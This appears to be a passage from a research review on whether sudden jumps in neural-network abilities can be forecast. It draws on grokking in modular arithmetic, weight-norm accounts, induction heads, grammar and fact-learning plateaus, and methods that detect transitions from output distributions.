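The circuit therefore developed over about 8,000 epochs in which the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The sudden improvement came during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit's output on unseen pairs. As in the linear networks of the previous section, a gradual internal change produced an abrupt change in the loss.

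The researchers could compute either measure only in retrospect, because both required the five key frequencies, which they got from the finished network. Another seed may lead to other frequencies, so the list from one run may not work for the next. They also measured how strongly the weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing which ones, but this concentration rose sharply only during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way of predicting when the transition would come. Restricted loss could show that a circuit was forming, but there was no theory of how low it had to fall before the test loss would drop.

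### Other circuits for the same task

If every network learned the same circuit, researchers could analyse one network and use the results to monitor the rest. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested whether networks learn the same circuit on a wider family of tasks that involve composing elements of a mathematical group. Their main example was the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings, the network had to find the single reordering with the same effect as doing both in succession.

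They found that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Each answer's score is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product multiplied by the inverse of that answer's matrix. The right answer scores highest. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found is a special case.

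A group has a limited list of basic matrix representations, which mathematicians can write down before a network is trained. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks consistently draw on this list, but which representations they learn, and in what order, varies with the seed and the network's design. In their main run, a circuit that tracks only whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps formed around epoch 250, and the other circuit the network used formed around epoch 50,000.

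This is better for forecasting than waiting for the finished network. Chughtai and colleagues tracked all six non-trivial representations throughout training, and someone could do the same on a new run without knowing which ones the network would end up using. But this is possible only because group theory gives a complete list of candidates, at least for networks that use this method.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that networks can also solve modular addition by a different method. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Networks whose attention weights were constant learned one that they call the Pizza, which takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle and works out the answer from its direction.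 The score for a candidate answer c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre and has no clear direction. The networks compensate by using several circles, so that a and b are not opposite each other on every circle.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between constant and normal. Networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock at a certain strength, which was higher for wider networks. All these networks had perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, so accuracy didn't reveal the change in algorithm. Once researchers knew about both algorithms, though, they could tell them apart from the outputs alone, because the logit for the right answer depends on the difference between a and b in a Pizza network but largely doesn't in a Clock network.

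Many networks used neither. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed the researchers' strict test for arranging numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. A progress measure based on a few key frequencies may have nothing to track in the others.

### Competition between memorising and generalising

Finding a circuit doesn't explain why a network that already answers every training example correctly would later build it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that a network that fits its training data can still reduce its loss by making its logits larger, and so its answers more confident. This normally requires larger weights, which weight decay opposes, so training favours whichever circuit produces the largest logits for a given weight norm. They call this property efficiency.

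On this account, grokking needs a generalising circuit that is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn, so the network memorises first. As the generalising circuit grows, the network can use it to produce confident answers more efficiently, and the memorising circuit shrinks. In a simple simulation, Varma and colleagues found that the delay before generalisation disappeared when both circuits learned equally fast, and that the network never generalised when the generalising circuit was made less efficient.

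Efficiency should depend on the amount of training data. Each extra example is one more thing to memorise, but a general rule for addition already covers it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that memorising needs one unit of weight per 100 examples and the general rule needs 15 units. Memorising 1,000 examples would need only 10 units, but memorising 3,830 would need about 38, so weight decay would then favour the rule. Both need the same weight at 1,500 examples, which is the critical dataset size in this illustration.

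Varma and colleagues tested the assumption about how much weight norm memorising and generalising networks need. They trained some networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorise, and others whose output came almost entirely from the trigonometric circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to produce logits of a given size, but the generalising networks did not.

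The researchers also predicted a reversal, which they called ungrokking, that as far as they knew nobody had reported. If a network has already grokked and training continues on fewer examples than the critical number, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising, and the network should lose its ability to generalise. The theory implies that test accuracy should collapse around a particular dataset size, and that the strength of weight decay should not affect that size, since weight decay penalises both circuits. Experiments confirmed both predictions for modular addition, and the researchers report similar results on other tasks.

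Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues called the resulting late rise to middling accuracy semi-grokking. At least six of their 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs showed it clearly. Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory also allowed for one circuit to dominate in every run.

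Ungrokking is the best evidence that analysing circuits can reveal something new about a sudden change, because Varma and colleagues derived it from their theory before looking for it. However, the theory predicts the conditions under which a network will generalise, not the timing. They say it is still unexplained why grokking takes so much longer as the dataset shrinks and why generalising circuits develop slowly. Their explanation also relies on weight decay, yet other researchers have observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a similar but weaker preference for efficient circuits, but they did not test this.

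### Explanations from the size of the weights

Researchers can measure weight norm without knowing anything about circuits. In the main run that Nanda and colleagues studied, the sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, so it also began to change well before the test loss.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained grokking mainly by the weight norm. They trained networks with the norm held at different values and plotted the resulting losses. Training loss formed an L-shaped curve, high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. Test loss formed a U-shaped curve, lowest at an intermediate norm and higher on both sides. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data almost at once, but it generalises only after weight decay has reduced its norm to the bottom of the U.

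This gives a formula for the delay. If the norm starts at w₀, generalisation needs a norm of w_c, and weight decay has strength γ, then the norm shrinks roughly as w₀ × exp(−γt), and the network generalises at about

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

Liu and colleagues found that, in a small artificial task, the delay before generalisation was inversely proportional to the weight decay, so halving the weight decay should double the delay. The time taken to fit the training data stayed the same. They also produced grokking in an image classifier, where it doesn't normally occur, by training on 1,000 handwritten digits instead of 60,000 and using unusually large starting weights. The classifier fitted its training data quickly and generalised much later. They obtained weaker grokking with film reviews and molecules, and almost eliminated it on an arithmetic task by keeping the norm of the weights small.

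These experiments show that changing the norm can create or remove a delay, but they don't explain why arithmetic produces grokking with ordinary starting weights when image classification does not. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to what the network has learned internally. A network with a poor representation of the numbers needs large weights to fit the data and does no better than guessing on new examples, while one with a good representation needs smaller weights and generalises perfectly.

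Other evidence counts against a fixed threshold. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) list several studies in which networks grokked outside the expected range of norms, in some cases without weight decay and while the norm was rising. They then tested the threshold directly, first by training small networks normally on addition modulo 59. These networks generalised when their norm had fallen to about 55, whatever the learning rate or the share of pairs used for training. In a second set of runs, they rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

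| Norm held at | Compared with normal grokking | Median steps until the network generalised |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 15% lower | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | Same | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 15% higher | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 30% higher | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at all these norms, so 55 was not a threshold. But the norm strongly affected timing. Over most of the range, holding it 10 per cent higher roughly doubled the time to generalise. A single rescaling made little difference, because the norm soon drifted back.

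None of the runs at the highest norm generalised before step 20,000. Truong and colleagues, whose earlier runs ended at that step, had concluded that a high norm prevents grokking altogether. The same problem affects counts of false alarms, because a run in which an ability "never" appears may just have stopped too soon.

A follow-up paper, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026), found that most of the effect came from larger weights producing larger logits. When the logits for the right answers are very large, the loss on the training examples is close to zero, which leaves little to drive further learning. Truong held the norm 15 per cent above its normal value, which made grokking take about 3.4 times as long, and then divided the logits by a constant to return them to their normal size. This removed 83 per cent of the extra delay for one version of the task and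 89 per cent for another.

The size of the logits is also a whole-model quantity, and it can be measured from the outputs without looking at the weights. The result applies to the usual loss for classification and language modelling. When Truong trained networks on squared error instead, raising the norm had about half the effect on timing, and the size of the logits didn't explain that effect.

The norm is harder to use for forecasting grokking than for delaying it. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) followed 14 runs that grokked after a delay. The norm at memorisation had almost no relationship with the time to generalise (rank correlation 0.06), but networks whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. The paper conjectures that the transition comes when the norm has fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent of its value at memorisation. Even if this is right,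 it gives only a rough date, because a norm that shrinks exponentially takes about 1.7 times as long to reach 30 per cent as to reach 50. The pattern also comes from completed runs that all eventually generalised, so it cannot show how often the norm would fall this far without generalisation following.

The whole-model accounts are more general, however. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) treats the weight norm as one measure of a model's complexity and describes grokking as a move from a complex solution to a simpler one that fits equally well. This description can also cover models without neural circuits, but it doesn't identify the simpler solution. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the network's weights to find it.

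Truong and colleagues suggest that the two accounts are compatible, with circuits determining what the network learns and the weight norm determining when. This fits the evidence fairly well, and Varma and colleagues' theory already combines the two, since a circuit's efficiency depends on both its logits and its weight norm. However, Truong and colleagues observed only that the trigonometric structure appeared while the norm was falling. They did not intervene on the circuit, so they haven't shown that the falling norm caused it to form.

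### A forecast from the first 400 steps

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, tried to forecast grokking from the training loss alone. They had noticed that the loss tends to oscillate early in runs that later generalise. To measure these oscillations, they filtered out the slow trend in the loss over the first 400 steps and calculated the strength of the remaining fluctuations.

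They trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and compared this early measurement with accuracy on unseen examples at step 10,000. Across the grid of settings, the regions with a strong early signal resembled those where networks generalised. In one run, the network had fitted its training data by step 300 and generalised at around step 7,000, so a correct warning at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps ahead.

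The main evidence for such an early warning is that two maps look similar. Notsawo and colleagues set no threshold for a warning and counted no hits or false alarms on new runs. They also counted every network that generalised as a case of grokking, even if it did so without a long delay. High learning rates can produce oscillations without grokking, which is an obvious source of false alarms. The signal is meant to predict whether a network will generalise, not when, although the researchers separately fitted a curve relating the time of generalisation to the share of examples used for training.

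A later section covers a study that scored forecasts on 466 grokking runs.

### How far this applies to language models

The abruptness of grokking depends on features that language-model training mostly lacks. Varma and colleagues note that modular addition has one group of circuits that memorise and another that generalise, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they expect these circuits to differ widely in how efficient they are and how quickly they are learned. The language model would then improve in many small steps, as in the quantisation model described earlier.

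Grokking also depends on the amount of training data. Liu and colleagues found that more data reduced or eliminated it, and they had to shrink ordinary datasets to produce it. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text and usually repeat most of it only a few times, if at all, so there is less opportunity for a model to spend a long period having memorised all its data without generalising. A model could still memorise one narrow topic and generalise on it much later, with little effect on its average loss.

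The total weight norm is a doubtful warning signal for a language model, even if it works well on small networks without LayerNorm. Most transformers use LayerNorm or a similar component, which rescales activations to a standard size and so cancels much of the effect of larger weights. When Truong and colleagues added LayerNorm to a one-layer transformer, the total norm at grokking no longer settled near a single value, and holding the norm of any one group of weights high delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. Only the norm of the final output weights, which come after the last rescaling, stayed fairly constant.

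The circuit analysis is hard to scale. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one layer trained on one task, and they note that their progress measures apply only to that task. Language models have no equivalent of the list of representations that mathematicians can write down for a group. But some of their circuits, most clearly the induction head, are simple enough to recognise in many different models. Varma and colleagues suggest, without having tested the idea, that efficiency might explain why the ability that induction heads provide lasted in another team's experiments when training included weight decay and faded when it did not.

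## Does the internal structure form before the ability shows?

In the grokking networks of the previous section, a circuit for addition developed over about 8,000 epochs before the network's answers on new examples improved. If other models also form a structure well before the ability that depends on it appears, researchers could treat the structure as a warning. The evidence from the best-studied cases is mixed. Induction heads appear at about the same time as the ability they support, as far as researchers can tell from saved checkpoints. In models that learn grammar or facts, the relevant attention patterns form before the ability, though only shortly before it for grammar.

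A structure that forms before an ability appears may not cause the ability, because something else might have produced both. In most of these studies, researchers therefore also removed the structure, prevented it from forming or supplied it early.

### Induction heads and learning from context

An induction head is the second half of a two-part circuit. Suppose the input is A B C A B and the model has to predict the next token. In an early layer, an attention head called a previous-token head copies the identity of each token into the position after it, so the position that holds C also records that B came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the final B attends to that position and raises the probability that C comes next. This works even for random tokens, because it depends only on the repetition. The circuit normally needs two layers, because the induction head uses the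 previous-token head's output.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked these heads in 34 transformers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to predict later ones. They measured it with a simple score, averaged over many texts:

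in-context learning score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token

A model that uses context well predicts the 500th token better than the 50th, so the score is negative, and a bigger gap between the two losses means more in-context learning. The gap was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Because loss is a logarithm, a gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token. Before the change, the ratio was less than 1.2.

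Induction heads formed during the same period of training. The average loss, which otherwise fell more and more slowly, also briefly fell faster, making this a rare transition large enough to see in the overall loss curve. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such bump and never learned much from context.

The models' predictions changed in the way induction heads would change them. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models became much better at completing repeats of the name "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because the passage had already mentioned Mrs Dursley twice.

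None of this shows that the induction heads form before the ability appears. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so they could have missed a small gap between the two changes.

They had better evidence about cause. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix every key with the one before it:

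new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this "smeared key", a head can find a token by what came before it without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it, and deeper models might acquire it sooner. Both things happened. In small models without MLP blocks, switching off the induction heads after training also removed almost all in-context learning.

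Olsson and colleagues worried that the heads and the ability might have a common cause. The model might be learning at that point to combine the work of different layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. The smeared-key experiment is evidence against this for small models, since a one-layer model has no layers to combine. They had no ablations for large models and described their evidence there as mainly correlational.

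Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) later confirmed the timing in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They examined Pythia, a family of open models with many public checkpoints, and found that induction heads emerged in most of the models soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Researchers have since revised the claim about what induction heads do in larger models, as the end of this section explains.

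### An abrupt change with smooth parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, asked why induction heads appear suddenly. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks on a task it could solve only by using its context. Each input showed two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then one of the characters again, and the model had to give that character's label. It soon learned to pick one of the two labels in the input, which gave it 50 per cent accuracy. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

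All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads, and their effects added up. The model could reach about 98 per cent accuracy with the strongest, Head 3, switched off, or with the other seven switched off instead. Someone who switched off one head at a time would therefore conclude that hardly any of them mattered. The model still learned the task when the researchers kept only one second-layer head active throughout training, but it learned more slowly.

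To find out what made the change abrupt, Singh and colleagues developed a method they call clamping. They fixed part of the circuit's activations at the correct values from the first step of training and watched how the model learned the rest. In these experiments, Head 3 was the only active head in the second layer.

| Part of the circuit supplied from the start | How the loss then fell |
|---|---|
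| None | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The previous-token head's attention and output | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and copying | Closer to a smooth exponential curve |
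| The previous-token head and matching | A smooth exponential curve |

They identified three sub-circuits from these results. One carries information forward from the previous token, one matches the current character to the earlier copy, and one copies the label to the output. Each improves fairly smoothly if the other two already work. Earlier researchers had focused on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy.

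Singh and colleagues illustrate the interaction with a toy model whose output is a product, a × b × c. Suppose each factor is a single number that starts at 0.1 and should reach 1, and that training follows the slope of the squared error. The product takes about 9.1 units of time to reach half its final value. With c fixed at 1 from the start, it takes 2.3 units. With both b and c fixed at 1, it takes 0.6 units and the plateau disappears. Each factor slows the growth of the others while it is small, as do the layers of the linear network described earlier.

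Clamping therefore explains the suddenness but doesn't provide an early warning, because it shows how quickly a model would learn one part if the other parts were finished, and in an ordinary run they are not. As with the linear network, to get a warning, researchers would need to measure the weak, half-formed parts directly.

The three parts also help explain changes in timing. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of different characters, matching became harder to learn and the drop in loss came later. Increasing the number of possible labels also delayed the drop, by making copying harder. Singh and colleagues suggest that researchers could train one part in isolation, which is much faster, to see how a change in the data would affect the full model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later studied a simplified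 task and transformer, and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. A later section discusses whether such results can predict the transition in language models.

### Grammar in masked language models

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which an internal structure formed before an ability appeared. The study trained BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. During training, some of BERT's attention heads begin to specialise in grammatical relations. In "the dog chased a small cat", for example, one head might attend from "cat" to "small" and another from "cat" to "chased". Chen and colleagues measured this structure by checking how often the heads' attention picked out each word's correct grammatical partner.

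They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other contains an error. The model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

In runs with three different seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise later in it. The jumps remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous metrics, so the scoring rule doesn't explain them.

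The structure gave little advance notice, however. It appeared just as the loss began to fall steeply, so someone watching only the loss would have known equally early that something was happening, though not that it concerned grammar. The researchers also located each onset retrospectively. For a measure f, they chose the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

which is the sharpest upward bend in the curve. This requires measurements from after the bend, and finding the maximum requires the rest of the run. In an example they give, Δ is 5,000 steps. Waiting that long to confirm the first onset would use up half of the 10,000 steps in which both onsets occur.

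Chen and colleagues then intervened on the structure during training by adding a loss term that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Treatment of the attention structure | Loss on missing words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
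| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Neither onset clearly appeared when the structure was suppressed throughout training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The result supports a causal link, but the suppressed models still did much better than chance. The penalty itself may also have hurt performance by discouraging the heads from using some of the most informative words in the sentence.

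Models with more of the structure weren't better at grammar. Encouraging the structure left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made the model worse at predicting words, and among normal runs with different seeds, the amount of structure did not correlate with ability. Someone monitoring training could therefore take the structure's appearance as a sign that grammar was about to improve, but couldn't predict from its strength how good the grammar would become.

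The last row of the table suggests that the grammatical structure competes with another strategy. When the structure was suppressed, the loss showed an earlier sudden drop, at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to this alternative. When they stopped the suppression well before this point, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, although the benefit to overall quality faded with longer training. When they stopped long after it, the structure never appeared in its usual abrupt form. Stopping during the earlier drop produced the worst models, so detecting such transitions could help developers avoid changing the training procedure during them.

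### Facts learned after a plateau

Factual recall is a clearer case of hidden progress, because the structure develops while performance is flat. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on short biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a person's birthplace, university, employer and three other facts, in varied wording. The researchers tested the model on new wordings, so it couldn't succeed just by repeating memorised sentences.

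The model quickly learned how common each answer was. Its performance then stayed at the level possible without information about any individual. If there were 200 equally common birthplaces, for instance, this would mean a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3, on each birthplace. Eventually the model began to connect people with their facts, and its accuracy rose.

During the plateau, the model increasingly attended to the person's name when predicting a fact about them. Zucchet and colleagues argue that this makes it possible for the model to learn the facts. Training corrects a model by passing its errors back through the connections that produced the prediction. If the model hardly attends to the name when it predicts a birthplace, little of the correction reaches the place where it could store facts about that person.

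They tested this by training new models from scratch with attention patterns taken from saved checkpoints of an earlier run. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Later checkpoints generally made the new model learn faster, except that patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the original model was attending mainly to words that showed which kind of fact was coming, such as a birthplace or a university, and had reduced its attention to names. A researcher monitoring this precursor would therefore have seen it get worse before it improved.

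Supplying the attention patterns removed the delay, which is stronger evidence than timing alone, but it doesn't show that the circuit is the only cause of the plateau. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data, which suggests that the model also needs several examples of each person before it can learn that the facts belong to individuals. Models with recurrent components instead of attention also showed a plateau. Making some people appear more often than others shortened the plateau.

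A researcher could therefore anticipate the end of the plateau either by monitoring attention to names or by estimating the plateau's length from the number of people and how often each appears. The second method requires no access to the model's internals, only earlier runs with similar data. Zucchet and colleagues didn't compare the two methods as forecasts.

In the same transition, as soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to give overconfident answers about people it had never seen.

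### An ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal

In the factual-recall experiments, the model had only part of what it needed during the plateau. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which the complete ability seems to be present before it shows in normal use.

They trained image generators on simple pictures of shapes. In the main experiments, the models saw large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but never small blue ones. The researchers then asked for a small blue circle. To succeed, a model had to treat size and colour as separate properties that it could recombine.

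At first, the models produced something close to one of the combinations they had seen, such as a large blue circle. Park and colleagues plotted each model's colour accuracy against its size accuracy as it trained. The path headed towards a combination the model had seen, then turned sharply towards the new one.

At this turn, they could get the model to produce the new combination by changing its internal representations, although an ordinary prompt still failed. They call this a hidden capability and compare it with the distinction in cognitive science between competence (having an ability) and performance (using it in a particular situation).

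The order matters for testing because a model that fails a test with ordinary prompts may already have the ability, and a change of prompt or a little more training could suddenly make it available. Intervening on the model's internals can reveal the ability earlier, but a researcher has to make sure that the intervention isn't creating it. A specific enough change to the activations might supply a combination of information that the model would never have produced by itself.

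In this case, researchers could also see the turn without looking inside the model, because the graph uses only the generated images, which separate classifiers labelled for size and colour. Scoring the two properties separately showed partial progress that a single pass-or-fail score for "small blue circle" would have hidden. But the researchers needed the intervention to learn that the model could already produce the new combination, because the sharp turn alone wouldn't have shown this.

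Park and colleagues also changed the order in which a model learned the two properties. It learned colour sooner when the contrast between the red and the blue was stronger, and size sooner when the difference between the two sizes was larger. They suggest that large language models have hidden capabilities of the same kind, but their experiments don't establish this.

### Timing in larger language models

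The Pythia models allow a more realistic test, though on simple tasks. Tigges and colleagues followed models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the beach, and Anna threw the ball to". The right answer is "Tom", and attention heads called name movers find the name and copy it to the output.

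Name-mover heads emerged after between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in ability. In another task, models had to give a plausible end date for a war that began in a given year. They learned this immediately after induction heads emerged, and those heads are part of the circuit for the task. Tigges and colleagues consider it reasonably certain that these components produced the abilities. Their ablations support the claim that trained models use the heads, but they didn't prevent the heads from forming during training, whereas Chen and colleagues did prevent BERT's attention structure from forming.

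The gaps between checkpoints also limit how precise "just before" can be. Pythia models process about 2.1 million tokens per step, and the checkpoints around this stage include those at steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, or roughly 1.1, 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens. A head that formed a billion tokens before the ability could easily first appear in the same checkpoint as the ability.

Above a certain size, models learned these tasks after about the same number of tokens, and on the task with names, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters were slower than some smaller ones. Tigges and colleagues point out that this fits the quantisation model described earlier, in which the frequency of a skill in the training text determines when a model learns it. A small model could then help predict when a larger one will learn a simple skill from the same data.

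On a harder test, there is less evidence that the internal structure forms first. In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) studied models with about 7 billion parameters, using 18 to 28 checkpoints of each. They measured how strongly the activations in one layer reflected the correct answers to MMLU exam questions. This internal measure and the models' MMLU scores both rose sharply after about 300 billion tokens.

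That doesn't rule out an earlier change in a few components. The measure averages over all the neurons in a layer, so it could miss a small group that began to represent the answers first. The researchers also didn't intervene, so their results can't show whether the change in activations caused the better scores.

### Heads that change their function

A warning system based on a particular head would also be difficult to rely on because a task can move from one head to another. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, Tigges and colleagues found a head in layer 4 that began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for identifying the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday, also stopped doing this, while another head became better at it. The model's performance stayed stable despite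 these changes.

To see whether the underlying method had changed, the researchers divided the circuit for the task with names into three steps. At each checkpoint, they measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected types of head. That share stayed fairly steady, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the final answer. The model kept roughly the same algorithm while different heads carried it out. Studies that end soon after a circuit forms would miss this, and tracking a function across all the heads would be a better way to monitor a model than watching a single head. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

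Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found a more fundamental change in some induction heads. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. In the prompt "hot, cold; tall, short; big", for example, the task is to give the opposite. An induction head can't copy the answer, "small", because the word doesn't appear in the prompt.

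To identify function-vector heads, the researchers recorded each head's average output on prompts that demonstrated a task. They then inserted this output into the model as it processed a prompt with shuffled example answers. If the right answer became more likely, the head carried useful information about the task.

Few heads belonged to both types, but heads that scored highly as one type also tended to score fairly highly as the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads harmed performance on example-based tasks about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused substantial harm. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types mattered about equally.

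In 2022, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affect this measure more than function-vector heads do, although the difference shrinks as models grow. The sudden formation of induction heads is still well established, but it isn't a good explanation of how large models learn new tasks from examples.

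Induction heads may still be a precursor of that ability. They emerge much earlier in training than function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt saw many induction heads turn into function-vector heads, but never the reverse, and speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. If so, the delay between the two would give much more warning than the nearly simultaneous changes that Olsson and colleagues observed. Researchers could test this idea directly by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear.

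## Can whole-model statistics find a transition nobody was looking for?

The internal warning signs described so far mostly depended on knowing the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues needed the key frequencies of a finished addition circuit, and researchers could track induction heads only after working out what they do. Such signs are little help if a model is about to develop a mechanism nobody has described.

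Four methods avoid the problem by looking for change of any kind.

| Method | What it reads | Sign of a possible transition |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing output distributions | Behaviour: the probabilities of generated text | The text changes sharply between neighbouring settings |
| Local learning coefficient | Internals: how the loss varies around the current weights | The coefficient pauses between periods of change |
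| Hidden Markov model | Internals: general statistics of the weights | The statistics shift from one typical pattern to another |
| POLCA | Both: the loss on single examples and the movement of the weights | A group of examples improves suddenly along one direction |

All four have detected changes that are hard to see in the average loss, but none has yet predicted a transition before it happened.

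### Comparing the text on either side of a setting

Physicists usually locate a phase transition with an order parameter, such as the density of water, but finding a suitable one takes insight. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) adapted a more automatic method from physics. They look for places where the probabilities of a model's possible outputs change rapidly, whatever the outputs are about.

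Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of producing a text x under two settings. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

D(p, q) = ½ × the sum over all x of |p(x) − q(x)|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. For example, if a model answers "True" 10 per cent of the time under one setting and 90 per cent under the other, and otherwise answers "False", the distance is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8.

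The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose something to vary, such as a number in the prompt, and test the model at evenly spaced values.
2. At each midpoint between neighbouring values, take the L nearest values on the left and the L nearest on the right.
3. Average the output distributions on each side and calculate the distance between the two averages.
4. Treat each local peak in the distance as a possible transition.

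Nobody can list every possible text, so the researchers estimated the distance from samples. In the first experiments, they generated about 10,000 ten-token outputs at each value. They needed the model's probabilities for each token but not its weights. Most of their results use a closely related score, which reflects how well an ideal classifier could tell which side a text came from.

Arnold and colleagues first used the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", with different whole numbers in place of T. The distance peaked around 42 for versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to follow instructions or chat. It stayed flat for the base versions of both and for the Pythia models. The researchers conclude that the tuned models seem able to order whole numbers and the base models do not.

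The flat curves are weak evidence about ability, because a base model tends to continue a text instead of answering a question in it. The model might be able to compare the numbers but not show it with this prompt. A peak doesn't show that the answers are right either. A model that got them all wrong would produce the same peak as one that got them all right, so someone still has to read the outputs.

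### The peak between 2020 and 2021

A simpler prompt, containing only a number, gave a less expected result. In every Pythia model tested, the distance peaked between 2020 and 2021. The models may have learned something about those years, perhaps because most of their training text was written before 2021.

Arnold and colleagues propose a different explanation based on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before the network processes it. Pythia's tokeniser turns numbers in a range just below 2021 into one token each, and numbers from 2021 upwards into two. A small change in the number therefore produces a large change in the network's input. The Llama and Mistral tokenisers split numbers by rules that don't depend on how common a number is, and those models have no peak at this point.

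This comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the model families also differ in their training data and design. A more direct test would be to give Pythia "2020" as two tokens and see whether its output then resembles the output for 2021.

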